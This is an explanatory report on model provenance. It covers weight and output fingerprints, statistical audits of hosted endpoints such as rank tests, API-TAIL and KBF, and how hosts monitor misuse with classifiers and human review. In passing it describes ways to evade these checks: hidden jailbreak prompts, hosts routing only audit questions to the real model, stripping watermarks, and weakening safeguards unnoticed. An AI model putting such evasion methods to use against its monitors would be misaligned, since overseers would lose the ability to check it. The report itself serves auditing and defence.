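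Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. The repository containing the analysis was later taken offline, while the argument continued in the international press. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the analysis, and that people argued for days about the score of 0.927 until someone showed it alongside the scores for unrelated models.

The score is suspicious but doesn't prove copying. Chen and colleagues later tested a fingerprint of the same kind, based on how weights vary from layer to layer. It correctly gave high scores to models with a shared base, but its scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from one series. A fairly high score can therefore have more than one explanation. HonestAGI's case would have been stronger if several different fingerprints had given the same result and an independent group had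 measured the normal range of scores for unrelated models.

A false accusation of copying a model can damage a company's reputation, and a company that did copy one has good reason to deny it. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore designed their tool to report only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation from another model, and to show the scores of unrelated pairs of models alongside the result.

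### Fingerprints in the outputs

Weight fingerprints are no use to someone who can only send a model questions. Output fingerprints compare how models respond to the same prompts.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and records the 20 tokens the model ranks as most likely to come next. The main version takes the ranking from a layer near the end of the model, which requires the weights. The paper also tests a version that needs only the final ranking.

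They compare two models' lists using Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two lists of 10 tokens have 4 in common, they contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different tokens, so their overlap score is 4/16, or 0.25. Wu and colleagues average this score over all 250 prompts.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average overlap |
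|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The 0.25 in the example is close to the average for unrelated models, but one prompt is very weak evidence because a few tokens can change the score so much. With lists of 10 tokens, sharing 3 gives an overlap of 0.18, which is below the average for unrelated models, while sharing 6 gives 0.43, which is above the average for a fine-tuned model and its base.

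Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise. If single-prompt scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is larger than the 0.17 gap between the two averages, the mean of 250 independent prompts would have a standard error of only about 0.013. More prompts don't remove real differences between pairs of models, though. Some unrelated models are more alike than others, and Wu and colleagues warn that the groups overlap too much for any single score to work as a cut-off.

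Pythia models of different sizes have the highest average overlap in the table, even though they share no weights. Their developers trained them separately on the same text. After a correction for shared vocabulary, their overlap is 0.35, about the same as the 0.33 for fine-tuned models and their bases. A company accused of copying because two models give similar outputs could therefore reply that both learned from the same public data. Comparing the weights would usually settle the dispute, because separate training runs on the same data don't produce matching weights.

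Output fingerprints also can't reliably distinguish a model's exact parent from closely related models. Wu and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one of the five and second for the other four. For two of those four, the top match was a version of the true base that the base's developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

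Compression also makes a model's origin harder to identify. An 8-bit copy of one model had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, and 4-bit copies of two models scored 0.82 and 0.85. The most similar pair of different models scored 0.81, so a heavily compressed copy can score about the same as a closely related model.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead, and needs only the suspect model's written answers. Correct answers are poor evidence of descent because any good model might give them, so the method searches 3,000 questions for ones that the original model gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way. The original model must give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must rarely pick it.

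They then ask the suspect model the best 40 questions and count how many of its answers match the original's. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which they classed as unrelated, matched on only 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the difference was much smaller, with 32 matches for the instruction-tuned version and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

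Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs gave a false match, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. It did slightly better, at 93.5%, in a second test where some models had different system prompts, search tools or sampling settings. None of the four rival methods detected more than 20% of the related pairs in the main test. That comparison somewhat overstates Stemma's advantage, because many of the rivals' failures came from differences in how the models were prompted. When every model was given the same plain prompts, the best rival detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

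### How many accusations would be wrong

Even a 1% false-match rate becomes a problem when someone searches a whole hub. Suppose a developer scans 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from its own. A method with Stemma's accuracy would find about 88 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models, so more than half of its matches would be wrong.

Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more derivatives. It is better to shortlist models with a quick output test and then compare their weights, if they are public. Zhang and colleagues say that their scores should not be the sole basis for an accusation, and that investigators should also look at licences, documentation and development records.

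Comparing every model with every other isn't practical yet. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the lineage of the models on a hub such as Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and that thousands of new models could be added each day.

### Watermarks and deliberate concealment

Developers can also deliberately mark a model before releasing it. Some watermarks change how a program picks each token of the model's answer. These are of little use for open weights, because anyone running their own copy can use a different program. Others are built into the weights, as either a faint pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a particular input.

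A watermark in the weights can give clearer evidence than a natural fingerprint, because the developer knows what to look for and two unrelated models are very unlikely to share it by chance. But the developer must add it before release, so it can't help trace models already released without one. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning, compression and merging, can make current watermarks undetectable. No standard test measures how well watermarks survive several such changes in a row.

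Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can remove or disguise both watermarks and fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their method against people trying to evade it, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that theirs would withstand a determined attacker. Combining several kinds of fingerprint makes concealment harder. A match is more informative than the lack of one, because the lack of a match could mean that the models are unrelated, that the method doesn't work on them, or that someone has hidden the connection.

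### What a model learned from

Claims about training data are the hardest to check. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the page's metadata. Even when a dataset is declared, its licence label can be wrong. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the rights holders had not given permission.

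Even a full list of datasets may leave a model's legal position unclear. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no stated licence and three have licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms.

Cryptography might one day let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing the data. A developer could show, for example, that it had excluded a certain type of harmful text. Casper and colleagues say that such proofs currently need far too much computing power for models with billions of weights, and expect them to be useful only in niche cases.

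Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is especially difficult to detect. The new model learns to imitate the old one's answers but doesn't inherit its weights, so weight fingerprints can't reveal the connection. Similar outputs are weak evidence of distillation, since models that learned from the same text can also resemble each other.

For this reason, the best evidence is often in the records that the company whose model was copied keeps of who used its service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and MiniMax of training models with Claude, and said it had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling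 models*).

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and they hold customer records that outsiders can't inspect. Even complete records would show only that someone had collected answers from their models. Linking those answers to a particular model requires evidence about its training. An independent auditor could look for the same answers in the accused company's training data, but the accuser and the accused would both have to give the auditor access to their records.

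## Is a hosted endpoint running the model it names?

Customers of a hosted endpoint see only answers and a model name, and the host supplies both. The name is only a claim, as Wu, Ying and colleagues point out in *Ventor-QTest* (2026). Many customers still have to rely on it because running a large model themselves is expensive. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, needs at least 16 data-centre chips to handle long inputs.

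Statistical tests called endpoint audits can check from outside whether a host is running the model it names. They are good at detecting a completely different model but less reliable when the host swaps models for only some requests. They can't show what the host changed or why.

### What a host can change

The most common change is compressing the weights to fewer bits. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists what hosts stated about 37 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Hosts advertised 16-bit weights for four endpoints, 8-bit for 15 and 4-bit for eight. They gave no figure for the other ten, one of which belonged to the model's own developer. Low precision isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. Moonshot AI applies 4-bit compression itself, according to *Kimi K2.6*, its model card for a later Kimi model.

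Hosts also choose the temperature, penalties for repeating words, and a default system prompt. Most don't document these choices. A dishonest host can send some or all requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define an honest service by two conditions, which must hold for every request *x*:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*))

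*M*\* is the model the customer agreed to pay for, and *S* is the system that actually answers. The first condition limits the distance *D* between their distributions of answers to a tolerance *ε*. The second requires the charge *c* to match the published price *π* for the tokens used, *τ*. A tolerance of zero would be too strict because different chips and software can slightly change an unaltered model's answers. Much of the disagreement between audits arises because they tolerate different amounts and kinds of difference.

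### The audit as a hypothesis test

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question prove nothing. An audit therefore compares distributions. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to disprove, is that the endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy:

*H*₀: *P*(answer | prompt, endpoint) = *P*(answer | prompt, trusted copy), for every prompt

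The false-alarm rate is the chance that the audit flags an honest endpoint. Its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one.

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model as a trusted reference, choose the settings and generate as many answers as an audit needs. For a closed model, the only reference is an endpoint that the developer controls. Unlike a lineage fingerprint, an audit may need to detect fine-tuning or compression.

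### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare each of the endpoint's answers with many answers from a local copy:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations. For each one, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy, all at the same temperature and at most 30 tokens long.
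2. The local copy scores every answer. At each position it ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. An answer made of the tokens ranked 1st, 1st and 8th scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3, or about 0.69. Less expected wording gives a higher score.
3. The auditor works out what share of the 100 reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, splitting ties at random. If 62 score lower and none tie, the endpoint's answer has a rank of 0.62.
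4. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference answers. About ten of the 100 ranks should then fall in each tenth of the scale. A different model tends to use words to which the claimed model assigns lower probability, which pushes the ranks towards 1.

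To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the *n* ranks from lowest to highest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

If the ranks were perfectly evenly spaced, the *i*-th would fall at (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*). The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if an honest endpoint would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

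The test needs only one request per prompt, and the prompts look like ordinary traffic. This makes it harder for a host to recognise an audit and send those requests to the real model.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak the model, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models. For 8-bit copies of two of those models, it was only 0.05, which is what an auditor would get by flagging 5% of endpoints at random.

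On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on another of their own chips. An older test, which compares text character by character, flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service every time. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer, and when Zhu and colleagues restored it, the older test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

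### Allowing for honest differences

The rank test assumes the auditor knows the host's settings. If an honest host uses another temperature or adds a repetition penalty, all its answers shift and the test may flag it. Mei and colleagues therefore widened the null hypothesis to count a host as honest if its answers fit the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which include different temperatures, penalties, default prompts and levels of compression.

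Their test, API-TAIL, relies on the idea that a change in settings affects all answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd under any setting. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs them through a local copy of the claimed model. For each token, the copy gives the surprisal *s* (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), the average surprisal *H* it would expect at that point, and the variance *σ*². Each answer then gets a score:

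*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

The auditor finds the temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by legitimate settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest provider's batch would contain such an answer about once in four audits. Some legitimate settings produce more, so Mei and colleagues set the threshold by simulating audits of an honest provider under every configuration and using the strictest result. The threshold was five to eight answers scoring above 3, depending on the model and the type of request.

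Partial substitution is hard to detect because an audit contains few substituted answers. If a host replaces 10% of its answers, an audit of 200 requests will contain about 20 substituted ones, usually between 12 and 28. Many of these will look ordinary. Even if all 20 landed in the top tenth of the rank test's scale, the 180 genuine answers would be spread evenly, so the top tenth would hold about 38 answers instead of 20. A legitimate change of temperature can also distort the ranks. When Mei and colleagues gave the rank test the same broad null hypothesis, its power against 10% substitution fell to zero.

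The table shows API-TAIL's power to detect several substitutes. "Short" requests have fixed settings and answers of up to 30 tokens, while "ordinary" requests use the host's default settings and allow answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Claimed model and requests | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
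| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The test is good at distinguishing the claimed model from models in other families, but worst at distinguishing it from its own predecessor. When the predecessor was served from its developer's platform, longer answers and more requests didn't help. A host could plausibly be running an older version, either deliberately or because nobody updated it.

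The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest and ordinary was 6.9%. That is good for a single audit, but an auditor who tested that endpoint every week would wrongly flag it three or four times a year. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in charges and takes two to eight minutes on one chip, so customers can repeat an audit that gives a suspicious result before accusing anyone. The study used real honest endpoints but simulated the dishonest ones by mixing answers from a substitute with answers from a local copy.

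Because API-TAIL counts 4-bit compression as legitimate, it isn't designed to catch a host that compresses a model without saying so. A customer who paid for 16-bit weights would need a stricter test.

### What audits of real endpoints found

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audits how a model uses tools instead of how it writes. The auditor asks the model to schedule a meeting, for example, and offers several tools that do the same job under different names. Models habitually prefer some tools to others, so the auditor repeats 20 such tasks 50 times each and compares how often the model picks each tool with how often a trusted copy of the named model does. In laboratory tests on 36 models, this method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarm when comparing a model with itself.

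They also looked for hidden system prompts by counting tokens. Hosts report how many tokens each request contained, and anyone with the model's public tokenizer can calculate how many it should contain. A constant surplus suggests the host added something. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% had counts that didn't match the model's official template.

Wang and colleagues then audited nine endpoints and found surplus tokens at five, which they read as signs of hidden prompts. Three of the five had only one extra token, which is too short for a meaningful instruction and could be a formatting quirk. The other two had 7 and 25. The rank test flagged seven of the nine endpoints, and the older text test flagged eight. AgentProv flagged two, including the one with 25 extra tokens. Nobody outside the hosts knows the true settings, so these results can't establish which method was right.

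Resellers, which forward requests to other companies' endpoints, have a stronger incentive to cheat when the advertised model is expensive. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests resellers with obscure questions that have numerical answers. It keeps the questions that the real model always answers the same way, even if wrongly, because other models are unlikely to repeat its mistakes. It then counts how many of the reseller's answers differ from the real model's and compares the total with the number of times the real model's own answers vary.

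Of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, seven were inconsistent with the model they named.

| Model | Weights | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 0 of 4 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one or two of 28 honest endpoints would be flagged by chance. Two of the seven flagged endpoints were close to the threshold, but on one platform 48% of the answers from "Claude Opus 4.6" were mismatches, compared with 4% when the real model was tested against itself. Cheaper endpoints seem more likely to be flagged. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price, and Fang and colleagues flagged five of the cheap versions and one of the expensive ones. The sample of open-weight models is too small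 to show that their resellers are more honest, although resellers have less to gain from replacing a model that is already cheap.

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, audited a DeepSeek model on six outside hosts and on DeepSeek's own service. They sent each of 12 prompts many times, asked for a one-token answer, and compared the frequencies with the probabilities that DeepSeek's service reports. They measured the gap with a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

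*D* = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

Here *q* is how often the host gives a given answer and *p* is how often the reference does. If the reference says "yes" half the time and the host says it 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.19. DeepSeek's own service scored almost zero. All six outside hosts differed significantly from the reference, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57. Tencent competes with some of these hosts in cloud services, but it has published the test's code so others can repeat it.

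An average can also hide occasional problems. In a second test using long answers, the host StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of all seven services but the second-largest extreme deviation. This could happen if a host runs many copies of a model and one is faulty. A short audit might miss the faulty copy, but a customer who runs long tasks would eventually encounter it.

### Why a failed audit doesn't prove substitution

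Either an undisclosed safety prompt or an undisclosed cheaper model can make an endpoint fail these tests. When Wang and colleagues added a prompt telling six models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rank test flagged all six and the older text test flagged four, although the weights were unchanged. In another experiment, the older test flagged three of five models when the system message was a single space.

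API-TAIL has the same weakness despite its broader null hypothesis. One host documents that it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that host's endpoint in 79% of audits that used short answers and 99% of those that used ordinary requests. An auditor who hadn't read the documentation might have accused the host of fraud.

AgentProv flagged none of the six models with the safety prompt, because the prompt rarely changed which tool they chose. For the same reason, AgentProv is poor at finding hidden prompts. It is also much less sensitive to partial substitution. In one simulation, a host could answer 60% of requests with GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.4 and still pass.

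Combining several tests helps narrow down the cause. If an endpoint writes differently but chooses tools normally and reports extra tokens, a hidden prompt is more likely than another model. However, the host supplies the token count and could falsify it. With open weights, an auditor can also run the local copy with 4-bit compression or a likely safety prompt and see which version matches the endpoint. Even if one version matches well, some other, untested change might fit equally well.

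Passing an audit doesn't prove that a host is honest either. Wu and colleagues describe a host that recognises audit questions and sends only those to the real model. Fresh questions that resemble ordinary requests are harder to recognise than a fixed, public list, but no test based on answers alone can catch a host that identifies every audit question.

### What would give customers better evidence

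| Remedy | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published settings and change logs | What the host says it runs, and since when | Customers have to trust the host or audit it |
| Tests by the model's developer | Whether the model works as intended | The developer may sell a competing service |
| Independent audits | Whether answers differ from a trusted copy's | They don't reveal the cause |
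| Hardware attestation | What software the host's machine loaded | Only the host can introduce it |

The easiest remedy is for hosts to publish their settings. A useful notice would include the exact version of the weights, their precision, the serving software, the default temperature and penalties, and whether the host adds a prompt or sends requests to other models. A dated change log would help customers work out why a product suddenly behaves differently.

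Disclosure also makes audits more powerful, because an auditor who knows the settings can apply them to the trusted copy and test one configuration instead of allowing for 19. A host that wants to keep a safety prompt secret could say publicly that it has one and show the text to an auditor in confidence.

Developers have a reason to test hosts themselves, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI said that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. Its test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is how closely the two services match in which requests lead the model to use a tool. If each service uses a tool on 2,000 requests, and 1,500 of those requests are the same, the score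 is 75%. The other measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

The November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* varied widely between hosts. For the September version of Kimi K2, Nebius scored 51% on the first measure, below the 80% pass mark. Groq also failed that measure, with 70%, even though all its tool requests had the right format. At Together, only 72% of tool requests had the right format.

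Many of these problems probably had innocent causes. Moonshot also tested vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many hosts use to run models, and only 76% and 73% of their tool requests, respectively, had the right format. So a host could do badly even if it ran the real weights with standard software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text the model reads.

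Moonshot AI has since expanded the programme. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, describes six tests covering settings, images, long answers, tools and programming. A full run of the tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. The company gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before launch, and it plans a public leaderboard.

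These tests are useful, but Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the standard. It has published half of the questions in its tool-use test, so a dishonest host could learn to recognise them. None of the six tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a host could weaken the model's safeguards and still get full marks.

Hardware attestation is the only one of these remedies that checks the software directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works. The host runs the model in a protected part of the machine that the host itself can't read or alter. When the software starts, the hardware measures it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, the customer checks the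 signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

Attestation identifies the model only if the measured software also checks the hash of the weights it loads. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model from its public files. But attestation covers only the protected software, so a reseller could still add a prompt to a request before passing it on, unless the customer's encrypted connection runs all the way to the protected machine.

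The slowdown no longer seems prohibitive. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that the protection slowed well-configured Nvidia B200 chips by about 1–3%, though poorly configured ones slowed by 30–40%. They didn't test whether it withstands an attack. Adoption is the larger obstacle. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers need the host's cooperation to adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a dishonest host.

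Attestation also makes misuse harder to monitor, because a host that can't read its customers' requests can't check them for signs of an attack. Any monitoring would have to run inside the protected software. Customers could check which monitoring program was in use, but the host would see only what that program was designed to report.

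## How do hosts detect misuse?

A company that runs an open-weight model for others can check the requests it receives for misuse. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists monitoring as something a host can do, even if another company developed the model. It is unclear how many hosts do this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that few organisations track violations of their terms of service. Their NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant said that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this.

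### From request to report

Misuse of a hosted model can include asking it to write code for breaking into a company's server. A full monitoring system has six steps, starting with checking the customer's identity and ending, in serious cases, with a report to the authorities.

Opening an ordinary account takes little more than an email address and a means of payment. Under stricter "know your customer" rules, the host also asks who its customers are and what they plan to do. UK AISI notes that this lets a company offer a model to some users and not others. But the customer is often a business with its own app, and the host can't tell which of the app's users typed a request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the policy for Amazon's cloud service for AI models, makes customers responsible for what their users send.

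Hosts run classifiers on both the request and the model's answer. Microsoft uses them to sort text into four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Code for breaking into a server doesn't fit any of these, so a host that wants to detect hacking needs another classifier. For images, a host can compare a hash of each file with hashes of known abuse material.

The next step is to examine the whole account. One request for attack code might come from someone teaching a security course, but forty in one night, each aimed at a different company, are harder to explain. Microsoft searches for such recurring content or behaviour and, when it finds some, may select a sample of the customer's requests and answers for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by an employee. Employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious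 pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time.

If the reviewer confirms the problem, the host contacts the customer. Except in severe or repeated cases, Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem, and it can suspend those who don't. AWS emails the address on the account and may suspend customers who break its terms or don't reply. AWS may also report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Its policy doesn't describe similar reports for hacking or weapons.

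| Step | Data needed | How long hosts keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Contact and payment details, sometimes proof of identity | AWS and Microsoft give no period in their monitoring terms |
| Classifiers | The current request and answer | Microsoft stores neither for filtering |
| Account patterns | Earlier flags, and sometimes earlier text | 30 days by default at OpenAI, 55 for Google's Gemini API |
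| Human review | The flagged text and what surrounds it | Up to 30 days at AWS, up to 90 at Google Cloud |
| Action against the account | Contact details and a record of the violation | AWS and Microsoft give no period |
| Report to others | The material and the account behind it | AWS gives no period |

The periods of 30 to 90 days apply mainly to closed models. OpenAI logs all use of its own service by default, including requests, answers and classifier results. Google does much the same for its Gemini API, but Google Cloud logs a customer's requests only after a classifier flags something suspicious.

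### What four hosts publish

AWS and Microsoft are large cloud providers that offer both open-weight and closed models. Together AI and Doubleword are smaller companies that specialise in running models. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes Together's rules on storage, and Doubleword publishes its own storage rules.

| Host | What it stores | Who reviews it | Can customers opt out? | Public totals |
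|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No abuse logs required for any open-weight model | Software; staff only for certain closed models | Yes, through a setting | Child abuse material only |
| Microsoft | Samples of flagged requests and answers | AI models, then employees | With Microsoft's approval | None in its monitoring terms |
| Together AI | Requests, if the customer agrees | The storage clause doesn't say | Yes, through a setting | None promised in the clause |
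| Doubleword | Customers' content by default, partly to prevent abuse | The storage clause doesn't say | On eligible endpoints | None promised in the clause |

AWS has tightened its monitoring, but only for closed models. In an April copy of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised that no human would review any customer's requests and that Bedrock would store none of them. By October 2026, it was keeping flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, and all requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It explicitly exempted OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and its list of models whose requests it kept included no open-weight models.

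One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models have less bargaining power. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. A developer that has published its weights under a permissive licence can't set such a condition, because the host already has the model. Logging would also be less effective, since a customer who objected could run the same weights elsewhere.

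AWS could run classifiers on requests to open-weight models without storing the requests. Its policy says that Bedrock "may use" automated detection, so customers can't tell whether it does for any particular model.

Microsoft's terms cover "Azure Direct Models", a category that includes OpenAI's models, but its data-handling page doesn't list the open-weight models in that category. Microsoft treats open models that come from Hugging Face or the host Fireworks AI as other companies' products and hasn't evaluated their safety. The data-handling page also gives no retention period. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's forum, Simon (2025) noticed that the page no longer promised to delete text within 30 days and asked whether the limit still applied.

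Customers can check some of this. AWS lets them look up whether a model requires retention and block everyone in their organisation from turning it on. Microsoft shows a "ContentLogging" value of "false" once it has approved a customer's opt-out. Both checks show what the host has configured, and customers have to trust that its systems follow the setting.

Hosts tell the public little about the misuse they detect. In the 2024 edition of its yearly report on child sexual abuse material, Amazon says that Bedrock rejects and reports known images. For other kinds of misuse, neither AWS nor Microsoft states in its monitoring terms how many requests it flags, how many accounts it suspends or how often it reverses a decision. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little information on how developers respond to violations or whether users can appeal.

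### Why most flags are wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, as does a search of a whole hub for copied models. For example, if a host receives 10 million requests, of which 0.01% are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will flag 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

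| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,945 flags are correct, or 1.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

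Catching the remaining 50 harmful requests would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless request in 10,500.

A host that suspended an account after every flag would therefore punish customers for about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. Blocking only the flagged answer is milder, because the customer can rephrase the question or complain, but it would still wrongly block about 50,000 answers.

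Human review can correct these mistakes, but at two minutes per flag, reviewing the 50,945 flags would take about 1,700 hours. If the 10 million requests arrived in one day, the host would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Rao and colleagues heard repeatedly that human review struggles to keep pace with large systems and that organisations sometimes skip monitoring because of the cost.

This is why hosts put a second automated check before the human one. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones. Reviewers then get 855 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, which they can read in 62 hours. But the second check drops 95 harmful requests that the first had caught. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models that react to the same alarming words.

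Counting flags per account also helps. If errors are independent, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more. Errors are often not independent, however. A security company sends thousands of requests that look like attacks, so its account accumulates false flags that resemble a pattern of abuse.

Hosts also struggle to measure how many harmful requests their classifiers miss. Reviewers can find false alarms by checking flagged requests, but to find missed requests they have to search the unflagged ones. In the example, they would have to read about 200,000 unflagged requests to find one that was harmful. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliably labelled data as a general obstacle to monitoring. A host that reports a 95% catch rate has probably measured it on a prepared test set, where harmful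 requests are much more common and often easier to recognise.

### Rerunning a classifier from outside

Outsiders can check part of this process if the classifier is an open-weight model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and a piece of text as input, then outputs a judgment on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. Meta's Llama Guard is another openly released classifier, which Partnership on AI describes as a tool for developers who build on open-weight models.

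If a host names the classifier and publishes its policy and settings, a researcher can run the same inputs through the same model. They can then change one sentence of the policy to see which decisions change, or measure the error rate for a particular group. If the classifier flags 300 of 10,000 ordinary questions from network administrators, its false-positive rate for them is 3%, six times the average in the example above. A customer whose request was blocked could check whether the published policy explains the decision.

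But the researcher can't reproduce the host's final decision, because that also depends on information the host keeps private. The classifier processes one text, while the host may also know that the account is two days old and has triggered six earlier flags. The host may require a certain number of flags before it acts, and human reviewers may overrule the classifier. Outsiders can measure the classifier's false-positive rate on their own samples, but they can't calculate what share of the host's flags are correct, because they don't know what share of real requests is harmful.

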